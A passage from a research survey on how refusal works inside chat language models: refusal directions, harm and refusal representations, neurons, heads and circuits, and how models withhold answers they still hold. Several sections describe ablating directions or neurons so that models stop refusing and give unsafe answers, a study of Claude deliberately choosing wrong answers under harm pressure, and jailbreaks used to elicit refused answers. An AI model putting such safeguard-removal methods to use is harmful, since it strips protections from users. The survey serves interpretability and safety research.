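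Each step in this chain detects something that is present. The chat format alone activates Claude's "can't answer" features, but this kind of refusal also needs evidence of harm. The graphs contain only active features, so they can't show whether the refusal features suppress features that would have started an answer, or whether something suppresses the refusal features when a request is harmless.

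Lindsey and colleagues looked beyond single prompts by using the transcoder's overall connection weights, which estimate how strongly features influence each other across many texts. They started from a general harmful-request feature and traced its connections back to features for specific harms, such as backdoors in hacking, that aren't tied to the chat format, and forward to refusal features in later layers. They also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Claude refused.

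This structure suggests that pretraining teaches a model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects them to general harmful-request features that trigger refusal. The features for specific harms are mostly active in ordinary text of the sort used for pretraining, while the general ones are mostly active when a user makes a harmful request in a chat. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data, but this is weak support, because a dictionary trained on text with few refusals will contain few refusal features, whatever the model has learned. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder gives better support, since several of the features it found only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B respond to kinds of request that lead to refusal.

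### The refusal direction

Much of this research starts from a simpler picture. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model they computed

r = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests,

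where a state is the residual stream vector at a token just after the user's request. These tokens belong to the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The subtraction leaves anything that tends to differ between the two sets of requests, whether or not it has to do with refusal.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on the direction r by removing the part of the residual stream that lies along it while the models processed 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but now they largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. To test whether r is enough to cause refusal, they added it while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

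The researchers compared many candidate vectors and kept the one that did best on both tests with a separate set of prompts. They therefore showed that each model has at least one such direction, but not that every difference of averages would work.

Removing the direction didn't always make Llama 2 give harmful answers. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 79.9% when it had no system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and to 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For the largest Llama 2 model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. At least in Llama 2, something other than this direction can also keep the model from complying.

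Even so, the two tests show that refusal depends on a signal that turns it on. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. If refusal were the default and harmless requests switched it off, the difference of averages would still separate the two kinds of request. But removing that direction would then take away the signal that holds refusal back, and the models would start refusing harmless requests.

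The tests don't show what the signal does next. It could raise the logit of "I", inhibit features that would start an answer, or reduce later heads' attention to the details of the request. In all three cases, removing the direction would stop refusal and adding it would cause refusal. The tests also don't show whether the direction represents harm or the choice to refuse, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones.

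### How refusal grows with the signal

Adding a whole vector shows that a signal can cause refusal, but not how refusal changes as the signal gets stronger. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured this in eight chat models, five from the Qwen3.5 family and one each from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families.

In one experiment, a single harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request was added to the end of 130 prompts that all eight models had previously answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose even on prompts where the model could correctly name, in a separate chat, the word that was there by accident.

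To find out what the words had in common, the researchers appended 24 harm-related words to each of 96 prompts. They paired each word with a neutral one of the same length, such as "garden" for "bomb", and compared the model's states just before its response:

For a prompt p and a harm word w, D(p, w) is the model's state with the harm word minus its state with the neutral word. This difference is the sum of a shift shared across prompts and words, an effect of the prompt, an effect of the word, and an interaction between the two.

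Keeping the request fixed isolates the effect of harm better than comparing two unrelated sets of requests. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shift shared across harm words accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences in the model's state, and the effects of individual words accounted for 15%. Different harm words therefore move the model's state in partly the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues then added or subtracted different amounts of the shared shift, with one unit equal to the average shift that a harm word causes in the model being tested. Subtracting 1.5 units from prompts with an inserted word lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 points. Adding 1.5 units to the original prompts raised it by 4 to 39 points. Half the amount had a smaller effect in the same direction in every model. Shifts of the same length in random directions changed the rate by at most 2 points.

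These doses are close to the shifts that real words cause, so they are better evidence about ordinary operation than the very strong pushes in many steering experiments. The signal doesn't act like an on/off switch, at least when researchers average over prompts. Subtracting 1.5 units undid only 41% of the rise in Llama, compared with 92% in Phi and the smallest Qwen model, so the words must also affect Llama in some way that this direction doesn't capture.

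Zhang and colleagues also measured the shift that each of 71,583 words causes in Qwen3.5-4B and used it to predict refusals on new prompts. The rank correlation between the predicted shift and the change in refusal was 0.92 for 40 words spread across the ranking. But a word's effect depends partly on its context. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile when the researchers appended it to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse anyway, but only at the 70th when they appended it to prompts the model almost never refused.

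In Qwen3.5-4B, a word's representation on its own didn't point along the refusal-related direction, although a simple statistical model could use it to predict the later shift along that direction. Late MLP layers contributed 73% of the shift, and attention that read the word directly contributed 1%. This is consistent with earlier components recognising the harm and later ones turning it into a signal to refuse.

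### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two steps also appear at different places in the prompt. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction with that at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing marks. The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, when it answered a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one.

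When the model answered a harmful instruction, its internal representation resembled those of other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but resembled those of harmless, answered instructions by the end of the prompt. When the model refused a harmless instruction, the representation resembled those of harmless instructions at the end of the instruction and those of refused requests by the end of the prompt. A model can therefore encode that an instruction is harmful and still not refuse it.

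The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. Adding either one made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two apart, the researchers followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

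The first result is more convincing. A direction that only promoted the wording of a refusal would be unlikely to make a model say "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must affect how the model evaluates the instruction. The second result is ambiguous because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. The refusal direction could be promoting that word directly, regardless of whether the model represents the instruction as harmful. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers described the refusal direction as shallow because it elicits words of refusal. The researcher added that, without the two fixed answers, a steered model may decline to respond instead of answering the question.

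The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. This fits the chain in Claude, where many features for particular dangers feed into a smaller set of general features.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was greatest in the middle layers, where the two averages were 0.95 standard deviations apart. The change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers, reaching nearly 40 times its early size. The harm and refusal directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The middle layers also carried little information about the language of the request. This could explain why the model detects harm in every language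 tested but refuses more consistently in some than in others, although its harm signal was stronger in English.

Refusal can depend on harm even though the two directions are perpendicular, because a later component can read one direction and write another, as a chain from harm to refusal requires. Adding the harm direction in the middle of this model had an effect that faded before the output, whereas Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction caused refusals. This disagreement is harder to explain, but the experiments used different models and different ways of adding the direction, and either difference could account for it.

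The signal for refusal may also form before the end of the prompt. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tested which internal states could trigger a refusal. A harmful word such as "bomb" had an effect from the early layers onward. The effect was strongest in the middle layers at the next few tokens, such as a question mark after "bomb", and weaker at later positions. These interventions show where a change affects the response most. That may not be where Zhao and colleagues found information about refusal easy to read, because a change made early has more of the network left to act on.

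### Several directions that pass the same tests

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, but other directions may pass them too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless requests when the vector was removed.

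The optimised directions had fewer side effects. Removing the difference-of-averages direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. So the difference-of-averages direction probably mixes refusal with something else that affects truthful answers.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that pass the tests. They found cones, which are sets of the form

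λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other. Any direction inside a cone can both cause refusal when the researchers add it and prevent refusal when they remove it.

It may seem odd that several directions can each be necessary. One way it could happen is for the model to refuse when the sum of two signals passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, and a harmful request activates each signal at 3. (These numbers are invented.)

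| Request and intervention | First signal | Second signal | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 3 | 6 | Refuses |
| Harmful, first signal removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | Answers |
| Harmful, second signal removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | Answers |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless, 5 added to first signal | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |

An experimenter who tested either signal alone would find it necessary and sufficient, and might conclude that it was the whole mechanism.

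Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one in an early layer may change how strongly later layers represent the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that remained unaffected when they intervened on the others, and found several that each controlled refusal. They concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal. But optimisation can find effective directions that the model seldom uses, so some of the directions that work may matter little in practice.

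*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal. These include hate speech, help with crime, and requests that lack necessary information, need abilities the model doesn't have or treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

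Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often models refused. At higher strengths, models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the form of the refusal, with some leading the model to cite a policy and others leading it to ask for missing information. However, differences in refusal rate are bound to disappear at strengths that make a model refuse almost everything.

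Removing directions separated the categories better. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models rarely refused harmful requests, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or too personal for an AI. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced every kind of refusal.

Joad and colleagues explain these results with sparse autoencoder features. Many of the features active during one kind of refusal were also active during others, forming a shared core. A long tail of more specialised features accounted for differences in subject and style. Adding any refusal direction would activate much of the core, which could explain why the directions have such similar effects. The researchers read these features just before the response, so the shared core is better evidence of how models produce a refusal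 than of how they recognise the reasons for one. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude, where the influential refusal features fell into several loose groups according to what they lead the model to write.

### Heads, neurons and dormant features

Finding a direction doesn't identify the components that write it. Researchers looked for those components in Llama 2 7B Chat by activation patching between requests that differed in one word, such as requests for instructions to make a bomb and to make a pie. Copying the outputs of just six attention heads from the harmful request into the harmless one, at a token just after the request, was enough to produce some refusal, and doubling those outputs made the refusal more explicit. The model still represented the request as being about a pie, since its response warned that pies could promote unhealthy eating.

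The six heads wrote similar vectors. Subtracting the average of these vectors could stop the model from refusing harmful requests, but disabling the heads could not. The heads are therefore sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it, and other components must supply the signal when the heads are disabled. Subtracting the average vector presumably works because it also cancels what those other components write.

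In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, leaving out neurons that were highly active on almost any text. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts in eight Llama and Qwen chat models, and by more than half in six of them. The largest fall was from 87% to 2%, in Qwen2.5-7B, and the smallest was from 90% to 58%, in Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within one point of normal.

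Fewer refusals didn't always mean more compliance. Herring and colleagues detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, and also had another model grade how far the responses complied. Those grades rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models. Some of the Llama responses may have avoided the usual refusal phrases without giving much help. The researchers also chose neurons by the size of the difference in activity between harmful and harmless prompts, regardless of its sign, so they may have included neurons that are more active on harmless prompts.

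The same search in the models' base versions also found neurons in the last tenth of the layers that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Amplifying or removing them changed what the base models wrote about but didn't make them refuse. This supports the idea that models learn the distinction in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects it to refusal. The ablation results alone would be weak evidence, because most base models refused so rarely that ablation had little to remove. Qwen2.5-72B was the exception, and ablation lowered its refusal rate from 35% to 21%.

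The mechanism also has backup components. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for autoencoder features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance. They found 110 in Llama, 77 of which weren't active on the harmful prompts, and 2,538 in Gemma, 1,656 of which weren't active.

Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, so Prakash and colleagues tried ablating only the active ones. This made Llama comply on 372 of 861 prompts, compared with about 600 when the inactive features were ablated too, and Gemma on 103, compared with about 280. The researchers showed that ablating features in early layers can activate previously inactive ones in later layers, which then help produce the refusal. Because of this self-repair, an experimenter has to hold the backup features at zero as well.

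Active refusal features may normally inhibit these backups, as GPT-2's name movers inhibit its backup heads. Prakash and colleagues didn't trace the connection, so the backups could also be responding to some other change the ablation caused. Most of the features they found related more to programming or punctuation than to harm. Some may affect refusal only because removing them disrupts the model in general.

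Refusal seems to be redundant across layers too. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, researchers took the difference between its average states on harmful and harmless requests as a direction. Removing each layer's own direction almost eliminated refusal, and sparing the layer whose direction had the strongest effect made no difference. But this doesn't prove that the layer is unnecessary, because the next layer's direction is probably similar, and removing it would also remove most of what the spared layer had added.

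Other components seem to inhibit refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero at most about one in 100,000 of a model's weights, chosen because they helped it produce harmful answers. Their models then also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. The researchers infer that some of these weights normally inhibit refusal. If so, a refusal depends both on a signal of harm and on other components not suppressing the refusal. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment doesn't identify which features those weights connect.

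### Whether a compact refusal circuit exists

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for a compact refusal circuit, arguing in *SafeEvo* that base models already contain one. They gave each MLP neuron in three base models an on/off switch and trained the switches without changing the models' weights. The neurons left on had to produce refusals by themselves, while the remaining neurons had to produce harmful answers. A penalty kept the first group small.

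The resulting groups contained less than 1% of the neurons. The full base models refused 16% to 48% of harmful test requests not used in training. With only the selected neurons switched on, the models refused every request, and with only the other neurons switched on, they refused none. Removing the selected neurons from the full models increased harmful answers much more than removing random groups of the same size.

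These results show that a small group of neurons can produce refusals, but not that the base model uses that group as a circuit for detecting harm. A stripped-down model could refuse every harmful request without detecting harm if it refused everything. The selected neurons also produced refusals far more often than the model they came from, so the training may have created a new refusal mechanism rather than found one that was already working. The removal test is better evidence because it started with the full model, but the training had also rewarded harmful answers from the remaining neurons.

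When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on one model, the circuits had an average overlap of only 0.26, measured as the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two combined. Two circuits of equal size would therefore share about 41% of their neurons. This is far more than chance, as random groups of this size would have an overlap of about 0.004. But most of the neurons in each circuit are missing from the other, which works without them. Yu and colleagues accept that the circuits aren't unique and interpret the result as redundancy.

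Their finding also seems to conflict with the view that fine-tuning creates the link to refusal. The base models that Herring and colleagues tested rarely refused, and amplifying the relevant neurons didn't make them refuse. But the two studies used different prompts and chose neurons differently, and some base models may have had some chat training. Orgad and colleagues noticed that Qwen's base models already refuse some requests, and suspect that these models had at least partial alignment training. Base models could also have learned the wording of refusals from chatbot conversations in their training text. Fine-tuning would then strengthen a weak link that already existed.

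In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested a circuit by using it to add refusals. They selected the 15% or 20% of MLP outputs that mattered most to the difference between refusing and complying. The weights that produce these outputs make up less than 5% of the model's weights. The outputs were concentrated in the first and last layers, and different categories of harm shared many of them. The researchers then trained only those weights to make the model refuse one category of harmful request, such as requests for help with crime.

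In Llama 3.1 8B, training only the selected weights raised the refusal rate for crime-related requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, while the model refused 2.6% of harmless requests. Training the same kind of weights throughout the model gave a similar refusal rate for crime-related requests, 86.0%, but the model then refused 15.4% of harmless requests.

This is good evidence that changing the selected weights is a useful way to install refusal, but weaker evidence that those weights produce the model's own refusals. Kasliwal and colleagues found the weights by adding the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer to each harmful request and comparing how the model processed the two versions. The method therefore favours components that continue a refusal once it has begun, and different components could determine whether one begins.

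The case for a compact circuit is strongest for the last part of the chain. A model that detects harm in many ways still has to turn those signals into a few opening words, so removing a small group of late neurons, or one direction that many components write to, can stop most refusals. The rest of the chain may still be large, and the group may not be unique. Llama 2's six heads could cause refusal, but the model could refuse without them, and Prakash and colleagues' ablations worked much less often when the researchers left the dormant features intact. A useful next test would be to remove only the neurons shared by all the circuits that Yu and colleagues found separately. Those neurons would be a good candidate for a compact core if refusal disappeared. Otherwise, the circuits would be better understood as alternative routes to the same response.

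## How refusal withholds an answer the model still holds

Removing a direction or a small group of neurons can make a model answer a request it had refused, so refusing doesn't erase its ability to answer. But this doesn't show what happens to the answer during the refusal. The model might never compute it, might compute it but not carry it to the position where the response begins, or might carry it there and then lower its logit.

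### Where an answer can stop

Suppose a user asks which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and a model declines to answer. Three measurements help determine whether the model computed "California" and, if so, where in the model the word was lost.

| Possibility | Can a probe find the answer? | Do the heads that copy answers attend to it? | Its logit at the final position, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
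| Never computed | No | There is nothing to attend to | Stays low |
| Computed but not read | Yes, at an earlier position | No | Stays low |
| Lowered at the output | Yes | Yes | Rises, then falls |

The second case is attention inhibition and the third is output suppression. Researchers have to take these measurements during the refusal. If a model answers when a user rewords the question, its weights hold the fact, but it may not have retrieved the fact while refusing.

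Whether a model retrieves an answer it withholds can depend on the prompt, as models trained to keep a secret show. "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word but never say it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the logit lens shows the probability of one such word, "smile", peaking around layers 30 to 37 while the model gives hints. This fits output suppression, but a model needs the word to give a hint and could refuse to reveal it without retrieving it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that readouts of a model's activations were less useful when someone asked for the secret directly. They attribute this to refusals in which the model never retrieves the secret.

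### A forbidden word

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 7B Chat a fact to complete truthfully and a word it wasn't allowed to say. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", forbidding "California" conflicts with answering truthfully, while forbidding "Florida" doesn't. Forbidding the correct word reduced its odds, p/(1 − p), by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. This is equivalent to lowering the word's logit by about 7, since lowering one logit lowers that word's log odds by the same amount. The average overstates the effect on facts in general, because the researchers kept only prompts on which the odds fell at least a hundredfold.

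They then divided the residual stream at the final position into 1,057 contributions: one from the token embedding, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from MLP layers. To rank these components, they replaced each one's output on the "Florida" prompt with its output on the "California" prompt, kept all the others fixed, and recorded the change in log odds. Replacing the top 35 together, 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, suppressed the answer as strongly as the real prohibition did. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models required replacing 36 and 34 components, respectively.

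This ranking alone doesn't show that the heads suppress the output. A head that normally promotes "California" would also rank highly if something upstream had stopped it from reading the word. The heads' attention and weights give better evidence. The ten most important heads put an average of 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the other heads. Their OV circuits also tend to lower whatever token they attend to. The top head, L18H9, puts 57.1% of its attention on the forbidden word and by itself cuts the odds of the right answer by more than half.

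The wrong answers also suggest that the model still holds the right one. If it normally ranks the answers to a question about a sport as "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" reliably makes it output "Tennis". The model seems to rank the candidates as usual and then lower the right answer and its close variants.

L18H9 resembles GPT-2's copy suppression head, L10H7, in that it attends more to the forbidden word when that word is also the expected answer. But it still attended to the forbidden position when Wang and colleagues substituted the representation of a different forbidden word, so it isn't simply matching a prediction with an earlier copy. Other heads work differently. For example, L31H27, twelfth in the ranking, gives the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention. The researchers couldn't fully explain the attention of any suppressing head.

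Some of the heads also respond to the wrong cues and suppress a word that the instructions don't forbid. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model completed the bridge sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions reduced this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the original output of the top suppressing head raised the rate for "California" to 37.3%, and restoring the top three heads and four MLP layers raised it to 94.3%.

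### When a user states a harmful purpose

A user who reveals a harmful purpose doesn't tell the model which word to avoid. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, a preliminary study from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. That is close to guessing, whereas always choosing the wrong option would have scored zero.

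Kamath and colleagues had already traced how Claude normally answers such questions. "Correct answer" features become active on the tokens of the right option. At the position where Claude responds, other features represent the need for a multiple-choice answer. Certain heads attend from that position to the right option and carry its letter forward. A head's attention score for an option is mostly a sum over pairs of features,

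score = Σ a(i) · b(j) · w(i,j),

where a(i) is the activation of feature i at the responding position, b(j) is the activation of feature j at the option, and w(i,j) is the head's weight for that pair. The weight is positive for the need for an answer paired with a correct answer.

Goel and colleagues found that in about 93% of cases, Claude still represented the right option as correct after the harmful statement, since the "correct answer" feature was more active on that option. The wrong choice often arose in the heads rather than in a later component, because the heads attended to the wrong option and carried its letter forward.

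The interference came from a feature labeled "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, this feature is active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. At the responding position, its interaction with harm-detection features on the text of the options has a strongly negative weight, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Its interaction with the "correct answer" features is negligible. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could change a head's choice.

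| Option | From the "correct answer" pair | From the harm pair | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +4.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | +1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

If the head divided its attention between these two options alone, the right one's share would fall from 95% to 45%. The share falls in this example only because the harm signal is stronger on the right option, since reducing both scores equally would leave the shares unchanged. It is plausible that the signal would be stronger there, because the correct answer is the information that would help someone do harm.

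Subtracting the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The feature carries no information about which option is right, so subtracting it can't have supplied the answer, which must already have been in the model.

Intervening on harm-detection features was less successful. Reducing one on the right option didn't reliably restore the answer, but increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Several harm features may act together, in which case reducing one would leave the others in place, while adding a strong signal to the wrong option could still change which option the model chooses. Goel and colleagues also found that parts of the activations that their features don't capture interact with "refuse and redirect".

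Claude therefore mostly withheld its answer by computing it and then not using it, while Llama 2 seems to have made its answer less likely at the output. The tasks may explain this difference, since forbidding a word gives the model a specific token to make less likely, whereas a harmful purpose gives it a reason not to use one option because of that option's content.

The base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. Post-training must have created the mechanism behind the behaviour or extended an existing one. Goel and colleagues found similar negative interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but report no interventions for those cases.

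*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives examples of Qwen3.6-27B changing its answers under similar pressure, so the behaviour isn't unique to Claude. But a model that changes its answer isn't always withholding one it still holds. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports errors in the labels of an existing harm-pressure dataset.

### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

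In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single change at one place in the model could turn refusal off and the reverse change could turn it back on. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and used questions with two options. In one version of each prompt, they told the model to answer with exactly A or B. In the other, they told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output "REFUSE". The two versions had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy internal states between matching positions.

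They first trained a linear probe to read the right letter from the model's state just before it responded. They scored probes by

information recovered = H − average of −log₂ g,

where H is the entropy of the right letter, and g is the probability the probe gives to it. With two equally likely letters H is 1 bit, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that guesses scores 0. The probe scored 1.000 on prompts where the model never gave the answer.

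During these refusals, the right letter had a higher logit than the wrong one only half the time. The state contained the answer, but the output layer wasn't using it to choose between A and B. The model also didn't seem to be lowering the right letter's logit specifically, because then it would have been below the wrong letter's more than half the time.

The researchers then copied states in both directions. The table shows how often the responses began with the right letter and how often they contained refusal wording (some did both).

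| Positions copied | Answering states into the refusing run | Refusing states into the answering run |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 100% answers, 50% refusals | 50% answers, 0% refusals |
| Last two | 50% answers, 0% refusals | 17% answers, 66% refusals |
| Last three | 100% answers, 0% refusals | 0% answers, 84% refusals |

These results are from layer 16, except the 100% and 50% in the first row, which come from layers 22 and 26. Changing one position was enough to release the letter, but producing a refusal required changing at least two and worked best with three. Liu and colleagues call this "broken symmetry".

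The asymmetry is narrower than that name suggests. Half of the answers released by changing one position still came with refusal wording, and getting a clean answer every time required changing three. In the other direction, changing only the last position at layer 26 stopped every answer, though it produced no refusals. Stopping an answer can therefore be as local as releasing one, but making the model write a refusal takes more.

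Liu and colleagues also base their case on the logits of A and B, which are weaker evidence than the generated text. Copying the last answering state raised the right letter's logit above the wrong one's every time, while copying the last refusing state left it higher half the time. The right letter's logit is also higher in half of ordinary refusals, so the copied refusing state reproduced the refusing model's behaviour as fully as this measure can show, though Liu and colleagues count the result as a failure to restore suppression.

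In Qwen, the last three positions hold a marker that opens a turn, the word "assistant" and a newline, so the signal isn't tied to the words of the instruction. It also isn't confined to one kind of component, since copying the output of a single head, of attention alone or of the MLP layer alone had no effect at layer 16. Copying the refusing states at a fourth position in that layer made the model answer every question again.

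### Whether the asymmetry is specific to refusal

Liu and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is a property of refusal in this setting, not of all instructions that override a normal answer. To test whether it is hard to restore the effect of any such instruction, they told the model to give the wrong letter, the distractor, instead of refusing. Changing one position could then restore either the right letter or the wrong one every time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same test restored the right letter 83% of the time and the wrong one 100%.

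The control rules out the broadest version of that objection, but the wrong letter is an easier target than a refusal because it is a single token and one of the two options in the prompt. "REFUSE" is not one of those options and may take more than one token. The researchers also tested instructions to output "C", "PASS", "NONE" or "SKIP", which are closer to "REFUSE" than the wrong letter is. They report that changing one position made the model give the right letter in every case, but not whether changing one position could make a model that was answering output "PASS" instead. If it couldn't, the asymmetry would apply to any response outside the options.

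Another control shows that patching can affect longer outputs asymmetrically even without any refusal. The model had to write a sentence beginning with either the right or the wrong letter. Patching changed the first letter equally well in both directions, but it reproduced the exact wording of the wrong-letter sentence every time and that of the right-letter sentence only 17% of the time.

### Stopping an answer without composing a refusal

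Liu and colleagues also tried to compress the difference between answering and refusing into one vector. For each of 256 pairs of prompts, they subtracted the answering state from the refusing state, then averaged the differences to get s. The differences were similar from question to question. They edited the answering run by

new state = answering state + λ · s,

so that λ = 1 adds the average difference between the two runs.

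At layer 16, λ = 0.5 reduced answers from 100% to zero, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at λ = 2. Counting missing answers as refusals would therefore underestimate the strength needed for refusal by a factor of four.

The model stops giving the right answer as soon as another token outranks the correct letter, but to produce a refusal, suitable words must rank first at every step. The edited prompt also still tells the model to answer with exactly A or B, and format instructions can reduce refusal. This could explain why adding a refusal direction produces fluent refusals more readily on harmless requests that have no such instruction.

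The paper's best evidence that the model holds a usable answer comes from removing the average difference from refusing runs. Copying a state from the answering run also copies that run's answer, so getting an answer this way doesn't prove that the refusing run had one. The average difference can't supply the answer, because it is the same vector for every question and the right letter varies. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 4 models, removing it at suitable settings eliminated refusals and raised right answers from zero to 100%. In Mistral 7B, right answers rose to 50%.

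The results don't extend to the larger Qwen models, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters. Adding or removing the average difference changed nothing in these models, although the difference was still consistent across questions. Changing the state at one position didn't affect their generated text either. Some of these failures may come from editing the wrong layers. In the 32B model, copying the answering state at one position had no effect on the letters' logits at layers 16 to 26, but it restored the right letter at all four deeper layers tested, from 40 to 58.

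### From two-choice questions to harmful requests

A model told to withhold a letter can work out the whole answer before it writes anything, and it doesn't have to judge whether the request is harmful. Detailed instructions take hundreds of words, most of which depend on words the model has already written, so a model that refuses a request for them at the first word can't have composed the rest.

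Liu and colleagues ran a partial test with harmful requests for speeches, social media threads and blog posts. They kept the 66 of 108 pairs in which the model reliably answered one version and refused the other. Copying states from answering runs into refusing runs produced compliant text in 59% to 64% of cases, depending on the layer. The reverse produced refusals in 45% of cases at layer 16 but almost none at layers 22 and 26. The pattern resembles the one for two-choice questions. But the copied state could simply make the model ready to comply, and the model could then compose the text from scratch, so the result doesn't show that the refusing run held any of the text.

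They also trained probes on a public set of harmful requests, 99% of which Qwen2.5-7B refused. The best linear probe picked the correct category of harm out of ten 52% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the model represents the kind of harm while it refuses, but not that it represents an answer.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked for refused answers in the activations of three chat models, using questions such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They recorded each model's activations on the neutral text "This document describes", followed by the name of the occupation or other subject. Linear probes on these activations predicted the numbers the models gave after a jailbreak. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlations were around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Probes trained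 on a base model sometimes worked on its chat version too, which suggests that post-training left these associations largely in place.

The neutral sentence contains no question and prompts no refusal, so the experiment shows what a model associates with an occupation, not what it computes while refusing. A probe could also succeed by detecting a related attribute, such as typical education or pay. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested only numerical attributes and say their results don't cover requests for help with a harmful task.

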